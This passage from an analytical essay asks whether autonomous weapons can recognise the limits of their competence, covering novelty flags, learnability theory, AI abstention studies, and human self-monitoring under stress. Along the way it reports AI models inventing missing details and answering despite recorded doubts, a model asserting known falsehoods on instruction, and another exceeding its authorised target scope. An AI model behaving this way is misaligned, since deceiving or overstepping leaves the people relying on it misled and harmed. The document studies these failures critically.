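Larger networks trained on more kinds of things learn more features, which makes novelty easier to detect. To measure how much this helps, Li and colleagues trained a helper program to separate known images from new ones by their features, using examples of both, an advantage no real flag has. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the helper fell more than 5% short of a perfect score on a difficult test. Real flags did worse, largely because they had no way to identify which features to use. The features that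 best exposed one kind of novelty made it harder to detect others.

An extra "unknown" class has a similar weakness. In one experiment the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "unknown" were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Likewise, if the drone's "unknown" examples were tractors and barns, it might reject an ordinary harvester but fail to reject one covered in steel plates. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside images also lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on altered pictures of things it knew. A drone trained this way might not fire at real tanks in snow.

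Models of the data itself seem more principled, but a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose known objects have measurements that follow a bell curve around 0, and new objects follow a bell curve of the same width around 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A perfect model of the known objects flags measurements far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the known objects far to the left flags high measurements only, and scores 0.92. It does better because the new objects happen to lie on the right. What a flag needs is the ratio

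probability of this input if it is new / probability of this input if it is known,

and a model of the known objects supplies only the lower half.

Flags may still be useful. A poor proxy can be informative, as it was for tankers in one of the ship collections, and Li and colleagues accept that the usual methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their case is strongest against relying on a flag for near lookalikes, which are the unlisted objects a drone is most likely to attack.

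### Mistaken for something known, or not noticed at all

These tests show the network one object at a time. A weapon's camera captures a whole scene, so a program called an object detector must first find the objects in it. The detector can mislabel an unknown object as a known class or miss it altogether. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts both errors.

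Some of the detectors in the benchmark were trained on everyday classes such as dogs, cats and horses, and tested on similar unknown objects, including foxes, bears and zebras. Others were trained on driving scenes and tested on objects even further from their known classes. Unknown objects close to the known classes were more often mistaken for them, while distant ones mostly went undetected. On average, the methods identified about 14% of the near unknowns as unknown. For the most distant objects, the figure was about 3% for flags that used the detector's output scores and about 9% for flags that used its internal features.

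An armoured harvester is a near unknown, so the first of these findings describes the danger to the farmer. Overlooking a distant unknown can also do harm. A drone does not attack what it has not detected, but proportionality requires an attacker to consider who is beside the target, and a detector that misses a stretcher or a cart full of children leaves those people out of the assessment.

Published scores can hide a detector's failure to find unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues found that one detector made no detections in 59% of the images from one set in an older benchmark. The usual AUROC covers only the objects a detector has found, so these images did not count against it. Engineers can lower the detection threshold to find more of the unknown objects, but this also produces more false detections.

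### What a flag can learn from familiar things alone

Two groups of theorists have asked whether better methods could remove these problems. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines novelty detection as learnable if a single method, given enough training examples, can get as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error. The method must do this for every permitted combination of known and new inputs, even though it trains only on known ones.

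They prove that no method can do this if the range is unrestricted, because known and new inputs can overlap. At three kilometres, for example, a tank and an armoured harvester might produce the same image. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the method chooses its rule from a family of limited complexity, as ordinary neural networks do, and those rules can accept infinitely many different inputs as known. However many tanks the engineers photograph, some inputs will fall between the photographs, and these could be tanks they have not photographed yet or something else.

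Strictly speaking, this last result does not apply to digital images, because there are only finitely many of them. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. But this exception has no practical value, because the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel grey images with 256 levels of brightness has nearly 10,000 digits.

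Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this standard is too strict. It requires knowing in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy, whatever the known inputs are like. They also propose a weaker standard, under which the method must eventually stop with an adequate rule, but no one has to know beforehand when it will stop.

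Even by the weaker standard, a lack of overlap between known and new inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable. It becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known size separates all known inputs from all new ones. The system can then accept an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. Because of the gap, this rule never accepts anything new. It rejects many genuine tanks at first, but fewer as the collection of photographs grows. If the known inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the engineers can calculate in advance how many photographs they need. Similar results hold without the gap if the frequency of known or of new inputs changes smoothly from one input to the next.

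The reply counters the impression that novelty detection is hopeless, and helps explain why flags often work on benchmarks, where the new images tend to differ clearly from the old. For a weapon, someone has to know how large the gap is. On farmland, it is the smallest difference between a tank and anything else that might cross a field, and a farmer could shrink it in an afternoon by welding parts onto a vehicle. A small gap also means that a great many photographs are needed. If a recogniser uses ten features and each photograph covers a tenth of the range of each, covering the whole range could take ten billion photographs.

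### A thousand detections

Suppose that a flag is nevertheless very good, catching 90% of new objects and wrongly flagging 10% of familiar ones. Of 1,000 objects that the drone detects and would otherwise attack, 20 are new. The flag catches 18 of them and misses 2. It also goes off for 98 of the 980 familiar objects, so 18 of the 116 alarms are right. The table shows how these results change with the number of new objects.

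| New objects per 1,000 | Alarms | Right alarms | New objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 102 | about 2 | about 0.2 |
| 20 | 116 | 18 | 2 |
| 200 | 260 | 180 | 20 |

The flag in the middle row is worth having, although an operator who finds that five in six of its alarms are false may well start to ignore them. Under the earlier penalties of 100 for a wrongful strike and 5 for sparing a real target, the 98 false alarms add 490 to the total penalty and the 18 correct ones prevent 1,800. With only 2 new objects per 1,000, false alarms add about 500 and correct ones prevent 180. The flag starts to reduce the total penalty at between 5 and 6 new objects per 1,000.

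Whether to use a novelty flag, and how to set it, depends on how common new objects are. Fang and colleagues point out that this cannot be learned from training data that contains no new objects. AUROC does not help either, because it does not depend on how common new objects are.

The assumed flag is also better than any in the ship tests. If the scores of familiar and new objects follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of new objects while wrongly flagging 10% of familiar ones requires an AUROC of about 0.97. The highest AUROC in the ship tests was 0.88. At that level, a flag that caught 18 of the 20 new objects would also wrongly flag about 345 of the 980 familiar ones.

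### An enemy who chooses what is new

An enemy, unlike a farmer welding plates to a harvester, has good reason to look for disguises that fool a drone, and can test them on captured equipment. The computer in the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had unencrypted memory, so anyone who recovers such a machine intact could try disguises on it until one works.

An enemy's easiest trick is to set off the flag by making a tank look unfamiliar, which may take only a few sheets of corrugated iron or an odd arrangement of branches. The drone then spares the tank. This harms no civilian directly, but the false alarms fill the operator's screen and give the commander a reason to switch the flag off, which exposes the farmers again. An enemy who wants to discredit the drone's owners could instead disguise a civilian vehicle as a tank closely enough that the flag doesn't go off.

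A 90% catch rate on objects that turn up by chance is little guide to the catch rate on objects someone has selected because they get through. The same point affects the theorems. Fang and colleagues' requirement that a method cope with every possible kind of novelty is a fair description of war, though it looks excessive for a factory or a hospital. Garov and Chaudhuri's finding that detection is learnable depends on a gap that an enemy would try to close.

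### A familiar tank in an unfamiliar situation

All this concerns objects that look different from the training images, or should. The tank with wounded villagers on its deck is a listed object, and the recogniser labels it correctly. A flag that compares the vehicle with the training images is unlikely to go off. The critics' deeper objection is that no improvement in such flags would help, because the unfamiliar part is the meaning of the scene.

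In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), the soldier-philosopher Schieman explains why this is difficult. He describes a "global reasoning problem" in which the rules of war seldom apply one at a time. Anyone following them has to reconcile each rule with others, decide which takes precedence, and compare the case with earlier ones.

His example resembles the tank example. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because fighters also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons from the scene of an attack. But the emblem exists to get help to the wounded, and an unmarked car full of casualties serves that purpose too. The car's features alone can't settle whether to fire,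 because the answer depends on why each rule exists and what is happening around the car, and almost any fact might matter.

The example also shows that a scene can be "unfamiliar" in two separate ways: it can be rare in the training data, or the agent can have a poor grasp of its moral meaning. Unmarked cars carrying wounded people are common in such wars. Footage from one of these wars would include hundreds of them, so a recogniser trained on it would not flag the next one as novel, even though the situation is morally hard. A tank painted pink is rare but morally simple.

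Engineers can answer that a flag could cover the whole scene, not just the vehicle. People lying on the deck would then count as unusual, and the drone would hold its fire. That might be enough on the thin reading. But snow, floodwater and a herd of cows would also count as unusual. Rainey and colleagues' flag rejected clean simulated images, which shows how easily harmless differences can trigger one. Designers could list the differences that matter, but that would bring back the fixed list.

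Some unfamiliar situations also look the same on camera as familiar ones. A tank at the edge of a field may look exactly the same an hour after a truce as it did an hour before it. The two cases then overlap completely, so no flag that relies on the camera alone can separate them. A radio message could, if the drone can still receive one and its designers have programmed in what a truce implies.

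A further reply is that a weapon only has to comply with the rules, whether or not it reasons about them. Schieman has some sympathy for this, but he worries that a program trained on examples of lawful conduct learns at best something that resembles the rule, and that nobody can tell where the two differ. He adds that such programs do well on cases that fall between familiar ones and badly on cases outside that range. This second criticism is about the technology of the time, and he allows that it may stop being true sooner than anyone expects.

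### Programs that monitor their own expectations

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began two programmes in 2019 that bear on the objection. One, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, aimed to build a system that can report to a human partner how well it is likely to perform a task under given conditions. For example, it might report that it drives reliably by day but has little experience of rain at night. In a related online experiment in 2022, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed had people supervise a robot on a simulated navigation task. Those who received the robot's forecast of its own performance beforehand relied on the robot more appropriately, and the teams did better.

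Such a forecast would give a commander part of what she needs to know before launch to decide where a drone may operate. It is less useful after launch, when the relevant change may be one that the forecast did not cover.

The other programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), dealt with changes of that kind. Its evaluators altered games and simulated worlds without telling the research teams how. They could change the rules, the way objects behaved or what things looked like. One result was HYDRA, an agent that uses an explicit model of its world to predict what should follow from each of its actions. It treats a large discrepancy between prediction and outcome as a sign that the world has changed, then searches for a revision of the model that would explain the discrepancy. Its developers built versions for balancing a pole on a moving cart,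 for a copy of the game Angry Birds and for a task in a world like Minecraft, and showed that it could detect some kinds of change and adapt to them quickly.

This comes closer to answering the objection than any flag based on appearance. A drone with a model of how tanks behave would predict that a tank near the front will move, fire or take cover. A stationary tank with open hatches and a crew lifting people on to the deck would contradict that prediction, even if the drone had labelled everything correctly. The drone could then hold fire and refer the decision to a human.

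A crew stopping for lunch would also contradict it, so the drone would still have to distinguish a harmless surprise from one that makes a strike wrong. That is easy in HYDRA's worlds because they have few rules, and a falling pole or a lost game shows the agent that something has gone wrong. The agent can then try again with a better model. But after a strike on the tank with the villagers, the drone's own measurements would record a correctly identified target and a direct hit.

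## General-purpose models that have no fixed list of answers

Premise 4 of the competence objection is that autonomous weapons rely on closed-world classifiers. This is true of the farmland drone, but engineers can now use general-purpose models instead. A large language model writes text in reply to text, and a vision-language model accepts images as well. Given a picture of the armoured harvester and asked what it is, a vision-language model can reply "a combine harvester with steel plates over the cab", even though no designer listed that as a possible answer. Premise 4 would not apply to a weapon that used such a model. Critics could still object to the weapon, but they would need evidence that it too fails to detect when a case is beyond its competence.

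### Open answers from a closed vocabulary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more, and softmax turns the scores into shares, as in a classifier. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vocabulary is a fixed list of building blocks rather than answers. With 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten, compared with the three answers available to a three-class recogniser. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the model can also write "I don't know what this is". A vision-language model also has an encoder, which converts patches of an image into lists of numbers that the language model processes along with the words.

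A model with no fixed list of answers can answer "none of these", but its training may not encourage it to. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, and declining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above 0. Designers have to reward declining, or penalise mistakes, if they want the model to decline.

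Confidence is also harder to measure than in a classifier. The model might assign a probability of 0.2 to each of five descriptions of the harvester: "an armoured combine", "a harvester with steel plates", "a modified farm machine", "a combine with welded armour" and "a tank". No description scores above 0.2, but the four that describe farm machinery total 0.8. Engineers have to group the answers by meaning, or prompt the model to state its confidence in words.

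A weapon also needs a rule that turns the model's text into an action, and a careless rule limits the system to a fixed list of answers again. If the designers instruct the model to answer only "tank", "armoured carrier" or "rocket launcher", it does the same job as the old recogniser and costs more. If they ask it "May I fire, yes or no?", it becomes a classifier with two classes. They gain from using a general-purpose model only if they decide what the drone does when the answer is "a tank, but its crew are lifting people on to the deck".

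Some researchers already use these models to describe scenes. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the objects in photographs, with their states and positions. They treated the list as a working draft that might contain errors, and reasoned from it using fixed rules. Such a description could mention the wounded villagers, which a recogniser with three vehicle classes could not, but this doesn't settle whether the model would hold fire because of them.

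### Questions that call for "I don't know"

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions lacked a vital detail, such as the dog's weight in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" Others rested on a false premise, asked about a matter of taste or had answers that nobody knows. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model refrained from giving a definite answer.

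Most models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows but much worse on other kinds, with scores close to zero on a set of medical interviews. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) abstained about equally well. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, and often invented the missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers.

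The reasoning models often wrote down their doubts and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that such models register internally whether a problem is solvable but do not report it. A program can therefore produce a good account of why it does not understand a case, which looks like part of what the thick reading demands, and still fail the thin reading by going ahead. A drone that logged "these people may be wounded" and then fired would make the villagers no safer. This possibility counts against treating the thick reading as simply a richer version of the thin one. Engineers could block a strike whenever doubts appear in the reasoning, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted those doubts as abstentions, the models also abstained more often on questions they should have answered.

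The models in that study, among them GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the problem remains. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, reports that failure to abstain persists across model sizes and families. It also found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. If the same holds for images, weapon testers could use pictures of invented machines to predict how a model will handle rare real ones, since they cannot photograph every unusual machine in a war zone.

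Several remedies partly work. Kirichenko and colleagues added a standing instruction describing when not to answer, and abstention rose without many needless refusals. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer "I don't know" when given a stated reward of between 0.2 and 0.8 for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that reward is the model's threshold under Chow's rule.

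*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which models were told to answer multiple-choice questions only if they were more than a set percentage confident. It concludes that confidence affects what the models do. The wording of the instruction also mattered. The experimenters tried 20 paraphrases on Gemma 3 with the threshold at 100%, where the model should almost always decline to answer. Only 13 of them made it decline more than 80% of the time. An officer who wrote a drone's orders in plain English would have to test how the orders were worded, in addition to testing the policy.

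### Robots with orders they should not carry out

Yeke and colleagues ran the test closest to a weapon's situation. They showed vision-language models 1,250 photographs, mostly of indoor scenes, and gave them 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. One instruction was to hand over a rubber duck when there was no duck, and another was to move "the wooden block" when there were several.

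Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B abstained least often, on 9.2%. Across the six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size again made little difference, and more reasoning reduced abstention.

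GPT 5.4's failures included 964 cases in which it picked arbitrarily among several candidates, 702 in which it treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed, and 430 in which it made up a target that was not in the picture. If a commander orders a drone to destroy "the tank in the field" and the field contains only a harvester, any of these errors could lead the drone to kill the farmer.

Prompts that explicitly told the models they could abstain changed the results greatly, as did prompts that gave them examples. The table shows abstention rates on 1,000 of the instructions.

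| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT 5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Permission to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models may have detected the problems all along but proceeded by default. That default would be sensible in a kitchen, where the wrong cup does little harm. But part of the rise may reflect a general reluctance to act. The test can't rule this out, because every instruction in it called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%, like the expert who never fires. The results on text, where standing instructions produced few needless refusals, make the first explanation more plausible, but they come from other models and other tasks. Even with the best score, a robot would wrongly accept 64 of every 1,000 such instructions.

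### Forecasting one's own success

Another way to test second-order competence is to ask a model, before it starts a task, how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked this about 1,140 programming tasks, and every model overestimated its chances. Successive Claude models became less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail (measured by AUROC), though most were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no improvement on either measure.

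Models make larger errors in judging their own competence on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the instructions told them to look for bugs. A weapon's designers could similarly have the model look for reasons why the object might not be a tank.

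*Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with a larger one, GLM-5.2, on tasks an agent does by typing commands into a computer. The table gives the gap between predicted and actual success, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models in the study lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by too little. A drone that behaved like this would become slightly more cautious over unfamiliar terrain, but not enough to match the rise in its error rate.

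These gaps concern calibration, which engineers can partly correct. Confidence sensitivity looks no better in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), at least for small models. The study had agents state their confidence at each step of simulated household tasks. One agent with 7 billion parameters, set to give its most likely output, stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the start of all 64 tasks, much like the observer who always reports 83%. Over whole runs, one untrained agent's confidence was quite good at separating tasks it tended to complete from tasks it tended to fail (AUROC 0.88). It was worse at separating good and bad attempts at the same task (0.65), where counting the steps taken so far did better (0.75).

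### Claude and GPT models of 2026

Evidence on the leading models of 2026 is less systematic and does not show steady improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, no longer its newest model, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower.

Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the rest, while its successor gets 57 right and 18 wrong. On a quiz where each mistake cancels one right answer, they nearly tie, with scores of 40 and 39. Mistakes matter more for a weapon. If each one cancels 20 right answers, the older model scores −150 and the newer one −303.

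Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. A confident answer from such a model may therefore not reflect the model's own estimate.

Newer or cheaper models are not always more factually accurate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucinations, or made-up statements, than the more expensive Claude Fable 5. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 in November complained of more hallucinations despite its excellent benchmark scores. These were first impressions, and a measured rate would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, so its sample excludes errors that users overlooked, which would be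 the dangerous ones in a weapon.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a large improvement in holding back from forbidden actions. In a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The American directive requires similar restraint of weapons, but staying within a set boundary would not have saved the farmer.

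### New puzzles that always have a solution

The same models have become very good at handling things they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle worlds where the player must work out the rules and goal without instructions. When it was released, the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every world and that frontier models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI had reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

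*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100%. That run used a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

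These results refute the criticism that machines are helpless outside their training data, at least for puzzles of this kind. That criticism concerned first-order competence. The results leave second-order competence open, because people can solve every world in the set, so giving up is never the right response. A perfect score also includes no mistakes, so nobody can calculate how well a model's confidence separates its mistakes from its successes. The 30-point difference between set-ups shows that a model's competence depends on the software and instructions used with it, so a weapon would need to be tested in the same set-up in which it is deployed.

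Knowing the limits of its competence matters less for a program that is competent enough at the task itself. A program that handles 95% of 1,000 unfamiliar objects correctly, and never declines, makes 50 mistakes. A second program that would get only 70% right, but declines nine in ten of the cases it would get wrong, makes 30. If the first program improves to 98%, it makes 20 mistakes and becomes the safer of the two. Anyone who arms it for that reason has to know that it is 98% accurate on farmland in wartime, and a score on puzzles does not establish that.

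### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the American war with Iran in 2026, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report written with a chatbot's help. CNN disclosed the case on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included components connected to a nuclear weapons programme.

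The analyst believed the chatbot's claim about the ship's cargo and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military. The format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying material more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

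In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) considers it unclear from CNN's account exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The reports also do not say whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. If it did, that doubt was not passed on. Otherwise, the case is a plain failure of second-order competence, because the system could have answered "I cannot tell from this manifest".

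Either way, a fixed list of answers did not cause the error, because the chatbot could describe the cargo in any words. An open vocabulary can even make a mistake more persuasive. Someone who sees the label "tank" at 0.87 may wonder what else the object could be, whereas someone who reads a fluent report may assume that question has been settled. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

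People had time to stop this error because a ship is slow and boarding it takes preparation. This supports keeping people in the decision, but they can't intervene in the same way when a drone has to decide on its own in the last seconds of its flight.

### What a laboratory has said about weapons

On 26 February 2026, two days before the first American strikes on Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement about military uses of AI. The EurAsian Times quotes him as saying, "Frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." The statement carries some weight because it goes against the interest of his company, which sells frontier AI systems and whose Claude model, the newspaper says, played a central role in the war.

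Amodei's sentence supports the critics' conclusion, but on different grounds. It concerns reliability, which can improve, and he wrote it before GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 existed. Premise 3 is that a certain kind of program cannot recognise its limits. Someone could accept Amodei's sentence and still expect a later model to qualify. In its launch announcement, OpenAI invites users to delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", but its examples are jobs such as filling in a tax form, where a person can check the result before it has any effect.

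### What fits on board

The largest models run in data centres, so a drone could use one only over a link that an enemy can jam. A drone without a link, like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia, has to carry its model. Storing 9 billion parameters at four bits each takes 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on a small computer. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes. The model also has to answer quickly, because a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres during a ten-second wait.

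A drone that is out of contact depends most on its own second-order competence, but it is also limited to a small model. *Blind Spots* found the two 9-billion-parameter models in the table considerably more overconfident than GLM-5.2. The abstention tests are more encouraging for small models, since size made little difference, but this was mainly because the large models also did badly.

A small on-board model could be useful with only the power to veto strikes proposed by the existing recogniser, for instance if it describes farm machinery or people on the deck. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed strikes are aimed at harvesters, and the model vetoes 12 of those along with 50 of the 980 aimed at real tanks. Under the earlier penalties of 100 and 5, the vetoes would avoid 1,200 in penalties and add 250, but the drone would still attack the other 8 harvesters.

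## How well people know their limits under stress, and what follows

The competence condition applies to soldiers as well as machines. If people also become worse at judging their limits in combat, critics cannot reject a drone merely for having the same fault. Psychologists have tested for this in laboratories, where they can measure it well but nobody is in danger, and in staged gunfights, which are more realistic but harder to interpret.

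### Equal accuracy, unequal self-knowledge

The clearest laboratory result comes from a Chilean study, *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* (Reyes, Silva and colleagues, 2015), which put 120 students through a standard stress test. The students gave a filmed talk and did mental arithmetic in front of three unsupportive judges. The team measured the stress hormone cortisol in the students' saliva, and later picked nine students with a high response, nine with a medium one and nine with a low one.

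A year after the stress test, these 27 students did a visual task. On each of 320 trials they saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with stronger contrast, and rated their confidence on a scale from "guess" to "absolutely certain". Halfway through, the experimenter came in and told them there was a problem with their responses.

High, medium and low stress responders did not differ significantly in accuracy, which averaged 83%, or in confidence, which averaged 84%. They did differ in confidence sensitivity, with an AUROC of 0.68 for high responders, 0.73 for medium and 0.78 for low. The high responders were as well calibrated as the others, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were wrong.

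The effect is real but modest in practice. Suppose each group's confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, and a commander discards the 17 least confident answers in every 100. About 11 of the 17 mistakes in those 100 answers would remain among the high responders, and about 9 among the low responders. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, about 14 would remain.

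With only nine people in each group, the difference was statistically significant only between the high and low responders. The groups were also based on how the students had reacted to stress a year earlier, so some lasting difference between the groups might explain the result. Reyes and colleagues think acute stress is the likelier cause, because the groups had similar scores for anxiety as a personality trait, and the high responders' heart rates showed signs of stress during the first half of the task.

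In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020) tested cortisol directly by giving 22 men a synthetic form of the hormone and 24 men a placebo before a similar task. In the first three of five blocks of trials, the men who had taken the hormone were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even after the team allowed for their skill at the task. The difference had disappeared by the last two blocks, which began about an hour after the dose. The trial included no women, and the experimenter knew who had received the drug, though not what the study was meant to show.

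The men who took the hormone did not feel more stressed than the others, and their average confidence was no different. So a soldier who tries to compensate by being careful whenever she feels stressed may not notice when her self-monitoring gets worse.

Results for memory are mixed. Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024), in *Hot metacognition*, asked 27 volunteers, all recorded as female at birth, whether they had seen certain pictures before and how sure they were. They did this at home and again after a 12-minute procedure in which they alternated between holding a hand in ice water and doing arithmetic while an assessor criticised them. Their self-monitoring did not change on average, but those who found the procedure most unpleasant and stressful monitored themselves worse. The study could not establish which caused which. In a second experiment, 36 patients with intrusive memories after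 a trauma showed no sign of monitoring themselves worse than 44 matched controls.

### Shooting when the uniform is unclear

In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) tested 79 male US soldiers in a virtual town. Figures walked towards each soldier, who had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. Only the camouflage pattern distinguished the two. The experimenters made some uniforms unclear by overlaying the two sides' patterns, for instance at 65% enemy and 35% friendly. Mistakes brought an electric shock from a belt around the torso in one session and only a vibration in the other.

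The table shows how often the soldiers shot friendly figures.

| Penalty for a mistake | Clear uniform | Unclear uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 12% | 27% |
| Vibration | 11% | 29% |

Unclear uniforms more than doubled the soldiers' rate of wrongful shots, while the threat of a shock made almost no difference. Unclear uniforms also made the soldiers more willing to shoot in general. The Additional Protocol's presumptions require an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to be less willing to shoot.

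Under threat of shock, the soldiers' average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, but they were not measurably less accurate. The drop could be an improvement if they lost confidence mainly in their wrong answers, or just timidity if they lost it equally in all their answers, and the averages don't show which happened.

The experiment is weak evidence that stress does no harm, because it produced little stress. Each soldier chose the strongest shock he was willing to try, and the experimenters usually set the belt one level lower. The soldiers' hearts beat faster in the shooting task when they faced shocks, but their cortisol and reported anxiety were no higher than when they faced vibrations. Cantelon and colleagues note that several earlier studies did find more shots at friendly targets under threat of shock.

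### A knife, a phone and a gunfight

Police training comes closer to the conditions of a real shooting. In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) staged a call-out for 122 serving Canadian police officers. Each officer arrived at a flat where a drunk man sat at a table with a partly hidden knife. The man held the knife to his own throat, threw it on the floor, and a little later drew a gun and started shooting. Once the officer had shot him, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone, pointed it and said he was recording. The guns fired laser pulses, and an officer who was hit received a painful shock.

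Of the 122 officers, 34 (27.9%) made at least one lethal-force error. Nine shot the man while he was threatening only himself, 20 shot the bystander and five did both. Most of the 122 reported tunnel vision, and 91% said they had acted to some degree on "automatic pilot", with little or no conscious thought.

Officers whose nervous systems showed stronger arousal were more likely to shoot the man with the knife, but arousal did not predict who would shoot the bystander. Heart rate, which peaked at an average of 150 beats a minute in the most dangerous phase, did not predict performance, and neither did the officers' reports of tunnel vision and similar effects. As in the hormone trial, how stressed people felt was a poor guide to how well they were doing. Baldwin and colleagues had no calm version of the scenario for comparison, so they cannot say how many of the errors stress caused.

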